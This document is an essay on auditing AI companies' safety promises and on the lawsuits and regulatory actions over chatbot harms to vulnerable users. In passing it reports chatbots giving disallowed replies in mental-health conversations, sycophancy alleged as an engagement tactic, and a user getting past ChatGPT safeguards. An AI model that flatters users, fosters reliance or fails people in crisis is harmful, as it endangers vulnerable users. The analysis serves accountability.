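Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. The minors most attached to a character have the strongest reason to pose as adults. Financial Radars' *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) describes an in-house model that estimates a user's age from their interactions and other data.

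Australia's eSafety Commissioner says the restriction took effect on 25 November 2025 and that teenagers can still use a more limited version. Character.AI introduced interactive stories, in which users choose between plot options instead of chatting freely. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Because of the settlements, no court will decide in those cases whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

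## Checking a company's promises against what it shipped

Anyone can compare a company's promises with what it later released, without waiting for a lawsuit. The comparison takes more patience than expertise, and it often shows that a promise covered less than it seemed to.

### An audit in six steps

For each promise, an auditor should:

1. Copy the exact words and the date, and save the page, because companies revise their documents. In the month after OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card, it removed a comparison chart and corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. The card has a change log, but many web pages do not.
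2. Classify the promise as a threshold, a procedure, a disclosure or an aspiration.
3. Find the product decision that the promise should have governed, such as the launch of a particular model.
4. Collect evidence from before and after that decision, starting with the system card and going on to outside tests, press reports and court records.
5. Look for an innocent explanation. The company may have moved a test to another page, or the promise may never have applied to that release.
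6. Record the promise as kept, broken, unclear or not covered.

"Unclear" means that there is not enough public evidence to tell whether the company kept its promise. "Not covered" means that the conduct may have been harmful but broke no promise. Both verdicts are common, and an auditor who avoids them will accuse companies of breaches that did not happen or credit them for tests that nobody has seen.

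### OpenAI's promise to test for emotional reliance and delusion

The first promise appears in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which said the company was adding emotional reliance and "non-suicidal mental health emergencies" to its "standard set of baseline safety testing for future model releases". The promise is to run these tests, so the scores do not affect whether OpenAI kept it.

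The next release came 16 days later. OpenAI reported both tests in the card for GPT-5.1 and described them as part of its safety review before deployment. The dig.watch article *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that the company announced higher scores on both subjects for GPT-5.2, which was released in December.

The evidence for the next few models is weaker. The cards of July and August 2026 give scores for GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so OpenAI tested those models at some point, but not necessarily before launch. OpenAI sometimes runs a new test on a model that has been in use for months, as it showed in October 2025. Readers can check the card published with each model for evidence of testing before launch.

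| Release | Both subjects tested? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Yes | The Instant version did worse than the October model on both |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Yes, according to dig.watch | Better than earlier models |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 2026 | Yes, but later cards do not show when | Mixed |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Yes | Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on both |
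| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Yes | Sol scored slightly below the June model on both |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October 2026 update | The card has a section for these tests | Not compared here |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | The card has a section for these tests | Not compared here |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

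The July card shows why it matters to look for an innocent explanation. OpenAI had moved emotional reliance and mental health to a later section of the card, where it tests them in simulated conversations. The October promise did not specify a method, so the change does not break it. An auditor who read only the main table of difficult prompts would record a broken promise, because neither subject is among the table's eight categories.

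The last row has to stay open until someone finds the two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's summary can't replace the card, because he tries to skip anything that looks as expected and so may have left out a routine test.

The record so far is therefore "kept" for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the releases from July to September, and very probably "kept" for the two in October. It is "unclear" for the three models in between, where only the timing is in doubt, and for GPT-6.2, but nothing in the record suggests a breach.

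This is a good record, but the promise was permissive. GPT-5.1 Instant failed 11.7% of the mental health cases, compared with 5.6% for the October model, and 5.5% of the emotional reliance cases, compared with 1.4%. OpenAI called both declines in performance slight and released the model. Its A/B test showed weak signs that the model did better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, and the company said it would keep investigating after launch.

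GPT-5.5 showed a larger decline. In the simulated conversations about mental health, it gave a disallowed reply 18% of the time, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It is unclear whether OpenAI had these results when it released GPT-5.5. Either way, the release of a worse model is recorded as "not covered" because the promise set no minimum score.

An auditor should also be careful when comparing scores from different cards. OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 0.507 for emotional reliance in October 2025, but 0.688 in the November card. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, and they seem to have changed within 16 days. Comparing GPT-5.1's November score with the August model's October score would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

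### Two promises from February 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI wrote that it would "soon" introduce a trusted contact feature for adults. It also mentioned new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and promised to share more about this work "in the coming weeks".

The first promise was to ship a feature, and OpenAI launched Trusted Contact later that year, so the entry is "kept". The promise would have been hard to break, since "soon" is not a deadline. OpenAI also did not promise that alerts would reliably arrive. Outside testers could check whether they do with a test account and a willing contact, but each test would occupy a reviewer who might otherwise be handling a real crisis, so it would be better to agree with OpenAI on a small number of tests.

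The second promise was to disclose more information, with a loose deadline. About nine weeks later, in late April, OpenAI again promised to share more in the coming weeks, this time about how ChatGPT recognises warning signs across long conversations. In May it described the safety summaries and gave some results for long conversations. That work is related, but it mostly concerns how ChatGPT uses earlier context, not how OpenAI simulates users.

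The July card describes the simulated tests, in which a grader marks every reply by the model, not just the last one. It gives results for seven models but leaves out the number of conversations, their length and who designed the simulated users.

That card came nineteen weeks after the promise, longer than most people would take "the coming weeks" to mean. But OpenAI published several other cards in the spring and may have described the tests in one of them, so until those are checked, the fair entry is "kept by July, timing unclear". A company could avoid this uncertainty by linking to the promised document from the page where it made the promise.

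### One promise each from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, does not let a business stop the model from giving emergency information when someone's life is at risk. This rule matters most in apps that other companies build on Claude.

The relevant product decision is the release of each new Claude model to businesses, and the entry is "unclear". Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60% of simulated self-harm conversations through the API in September 2026, but this is not clear evidence of a breach because a conversation could fail for many reasons besides a missing helpline. Anthropic also ran those tests without any instructions from a business, so they could not show whether such instructions would override the rule.

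An outsider could settle much of this in a day or two. They would give Claude the instructions of an imaginary homework app, including one to stay on topic and never mention outside services, and run 300 conversations in which a simulated user reveals a clear danger to their life. If Claude gave emergency information every time, the rule of three would put the failure rate for such conversations below about 1%. A few failures would show that businesses need their own safeguard, but would not prove bad faith, since Anthropic has never claimed that its models follow the constitution perfectly.

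Google's case is a clearer breach. In July 2023 Google and other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases", including the safety evaluations. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying users of its Gemini app, and within days to free users as well. It did not publish the model card, its equivalent of a short system card, until 16 April.

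Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. This explanation is much less persuasive for a model that anyone with a free account could use than it would be for a trial with a few thousand testers, since a distressed person who opened the app in those three weeks faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. Google's better defence is that the commitment set no deadline. Still, such a report is meant to inform people about a model they can already use, so "broken, then repaired within a month" seems the right entry. The breach was mild, and it is worth recording mainly because other companies can also call their releases experimental.

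### What an outsider cannot check

Some of the most important promises are hard to check from outside the company. After the sycophancy rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when the measurements looked good. But the public sees only the launches that go ahead. Outsiders would not know if OpenAI had since held back a version because experienced testers disliked it, and they would learn that it had overruled those testers only if one of them spoke to a journalist.

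Promises to keep investigating are also hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would look into why GPT-5.6 Sol's offline tests and user trials disagreed, but it could do this thoroughly and publish nothing. Outsiders can't check the results of the user trials either. OpenAI's November 2025 card described them only in words such as "slight" and "low statistical confidence", with no failure rates or numbers of users.

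An outsider also can't tell whether OpenAI got a score before or after deciding to launch, how many candidate versions it tested before choosing one, or whether anyone objected. The dated test results, the list of rejected candidates, and the notes of the meeting that approved the release would answer most of these questions. Companies rarely publish such records, but a court can order a company to hand them over.

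### What plaintiffs have to prove

In discovery, the pretrial stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Relevance depends on what the plaintiffs have to prove. The cases against chatbot companies rely mainly on three legal theories.

In a defective design claim, plaintiffs argue that the product was unreasonably dangerous as built. In California, if they show that the design caused an injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The company will struggle to defend the version it released if it already had another that was nearly as useful and handled suicidal users better.

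In a failure-to-warn claim, plaintiffs argue that the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately warn users. A poor internal test score from before the launch would be powerful evidence. Not having run a test can also help the plaintiffs if a careful company would have run one.

The third theory is deception. It is illegal for a company to mislead customers about the safety of its product or make factual claims without a reasonable basis. An attorney general can often bring such a case without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the private lawsuits. But the company's statement has to be specific enough to be false, and courts tend to dismiss phrases such as "built with care" as ordinary sales talk.

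| Case | Main theories | Tests and promises at issue | Defence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinated California cases, including Raine | Defective design, failure to warn | GPT-4o's launch tests and its scores in long conversations | ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help, and he bypassed safeguards | Pending |
| Florida's suit, June 2026 | Harm to users and misleading safety claims | Allegedly rushed testing | OpenAI has said its process for GPT-4o was deliberate | Pending in October 2026 |
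| Eight state suits, October 2026 | Deceptive safety claims, misuse of children's data | Assurances to parents, age ratings and a pledge on safety research | ChatGPT has protections for teenagers, and outside experts review it | Pending |
| Garcia v. Character.AI and Google | Defective design, failure to warn, deceptive practices | What the founders allegedly knew before launch | Free speech; Google denied responsibility for the app | Settled in January 2026 |

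### The coordinated California cases

The combined lawsuits against OpenAI in California are officially called Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431). Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, but one judge handles the questions the cases share, so a single order to produce the test records for GPT-4o can serve every family whose relative used that model.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and its co-counsel filed a dozen complaints before October 2026 and four more on 14 October. The organisation expects the new cases to join the others in the proceeding.

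The Raine family relies on GPT-4o's scores from August 2025, which are weak evidence about a decision OpenAI made in May 2024. Discovery matters because OpenAI's internal records from that time would show what it measured and who saw the results.

Causation will probably be the hardest issue, because a jury would have to decide what would have happened with a better-designed product. Test results can support one answer, for example by showing that a different version usually ended such conversations safely, but they cannot prove it.

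OpenAI may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The law fits poorly with replies that a company's own model writes, though the courts have not settled whether it covers them.

In its February 2026 statement, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment and said it would seek only information relevant to the case and its specific allegations. Discovery can be painful for families too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial. Such requests may have a legal purpose, such as finding witnesses to his state of mind, but the fear of receiving one could discourage other families from suing.

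Discovery doesn't necessarily inform the public either. Companies routinely ask judges to keep documents confidential, and a settlement before trial can leave most of them sealed. A judge can refuse, at least when the public interest is strong, as with the December 2026 order to release the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations.

### Nine states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states share the same outside lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis, especially to parents, that a harmful product was safe.

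The states use OpenAI's promises much as an auditor would. They point to the company's pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they allege it did not fulfil, and to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also cite its largely abandoned non-profit status as part of what they call a façade of safety. A lawsuit can go further than an audit in checking the computing pledge. Nobody outside OpenAI can see how it divides its computing power between safety research and other work, but the company keeps records that would show this, and the states can seek them through the lawsuit.

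The states also allege that whistleblowers had warned OpenAI of the dangers, and that the company moved from one release to the next without enough safety tests. They say sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion are ways to keep people using the product. Iowa has added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which has little to do with vulnerable users.

The claims differ in strength. An age rating is specific, and the states can compare it with what the app showed to 13-year-olds. OpenAI's alleged description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" is much vaguer, and the company could reasonably argue that no sensible adult takes it as a guarantee. The dates will also matter, because a statement about parental alerts might have been false when OpenAI published it and true a month later, after the alerts were fixed.

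In response to a lawsuit by eight states, OpenAI says it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). It says that users under 18 need a parent's permission and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, building skills or productivity. That figure describes typical use, not how well the protections work for teenagers at risk. The parental permission rule may help the states if they can show that OpenAI did little to enforce it.

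Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims at once and reach different conclusions. Separate cases are costly for OpenAI to defend, and they give the states nine chances to get a useful document into the public record.

The states have a recent success to follow. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta accepted stronger safety measures that did not bind its rivals, and soon urged them to adopt similar ones. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Levy that the company wants policies that apply to the whole AI industry, "not just one company". That aim is sensible, but it would also benefit OpenAI, since a new rule for everyone usually costs a company less than a penalty for past conduct.

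A proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data was filed in federal court in California the day before the eight state suits. The case is not about mental health, but it could produce evidence about how well the company knew which of its users were children.

### Regulators who can ask before they sue

Regulators can obtain documents without first filing a lawsuit. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC asked about testing before and after launch, and about how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters and enforce age limits.

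The FTC issued these orders under Section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it study an industry by requiring companies to answer questions, without accusing them of breaking the law. The orders may be the best attempt so far to ask several developers the same questions about testing. Their value to the public is limited because the answers are largely confidential and the agency decides what to publish.

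The 2026 subpoenas are more serious for the companies that received them. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and that it had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The legal theory is unfair or deceptive conduct, so a case could rest on a mismatch between a company's published safeguards and its internal records. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena does not mean the FTC has found that a company did anything wrong.

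In August 2025 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health support. He was concerned about companies that let a chatbot present itself as a source of therapy. The suits against OpenAI also allege deception, but about the results of its safety tests, which they say it exaggerated. Companies usually defend themselves by saying that they label their characters as artificial and tell users that the characters are not professionals. Investigators can test that defence by checking whether the chatbot contradicts these disclaimers when a teenager asks.

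### Character.AI, Google and the question of what a product is

Before a court can decide whether a chatbot's design is defective, it has to decide whether the chatbot is a product. Product liability law developed around things like cars and ladders, and courts have usually refused to apply it to the ideas in a book. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech.

In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the ideas expressed in conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Google argued that it had not built or run the app, but the judge allowed claims that it had supplied a component and assisted Character.AI. A company that provides the technology behind a chatbot may therefore face a lawsuit even if the chatbot carries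 another company's name.

The ruling helps other plaintiffs but does not bind the California courts. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer protection law, alleging that the company had exposed children to harm while presenting its app as safe. A state has less reason than a family to settle quietly, because it sues partly to change how the whole industry behaves.

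### Does liability make companies promise less?

When a company publishes a specific promise, its opponents can quote it against the company. Suppose a company is considering a public limit on bad replies to suicidal users, and thinks it has a 10% chance of missing the limit and paying $200 million in penalties. (Both figures are invented.) Publishing the limit would then cost $20 million on average, while publishing no limit would cost nothing under deception law alone. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise only that it takes safety seriously.

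There are signs of such caution. Anthropic now separates its firm commitments from public goals that it may miss, and OpenAI's cards include warnings about how to read their scores. But this is weak evidence that liability is the cause. Anthropic said it made the change because it could not commit to acting alone, and a careful scientist would include OpenAI's warnings even if nobody had ever sued the company.

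Lawsuits did not stop OpenAI from publishing safety results. The company published its new mental health scores, including an embarrassing 0.273 for the August version of GPT-5, two months after the Raine family sued. It published its first tests for users under 18 two months after Florida sued. The lawsuits may not have caused either disclosure, since OpenAI had been working on both subjects for some time.

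One reason may be that the three legal theories give companies different incentives. Under deception law, a company is liable only for what it says, so it has a reason to say less. Under claims of defective design and failure to warn, it can be liable for a dangerous product whether or not it said anything about it. A company that tested carefully and published the results can show them to a jury, while one that ran no tests has to explain why. The worry about vaguer promises therefore seems most serious where deception is the only claim, as it may be in some of the state cases.

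Liability could also discourage testing itself, because a company that runs no tests has no bad scores to hand over in discovery. The law gives companies that improve their products some protection, since plaintiffs in most American courts cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection does not extend to strict product liability, which does not require proof of negligence. In the California cases, OpenAI's safer models could therefore become evidence that the older ones were defectively designed. A company that sells to a billion people can hardly stop improving its product for this reason, but it might publish fewer comparisons of old and new versions.

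Privacy law suggests a way to limit these effects. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information from its residents to post a privacy policy, and the FTC has punished companies that broke theirs. Companies could not avoid liability by publishing nothing, but many wrote policies so broad that they were difficult to break. A duty to publish therefore needs to specify the content.

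A law could require companies to publish, with each chatbot release, failure rates for the same few kinds of harm, the number of test cases and the date of the test. It could protect companies that honestly report bad results while still penalizing those that report results they know to be false. California's SB 53 already does something similar for catastrophic risk by forbidding misleading statements, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A chatbot law like this would make it much harder for a company to release a worse model without telling anyone, though it would not force the company to promise a particular score. Auditors would no longer need a lawsuit to find out when the company had tested a model.
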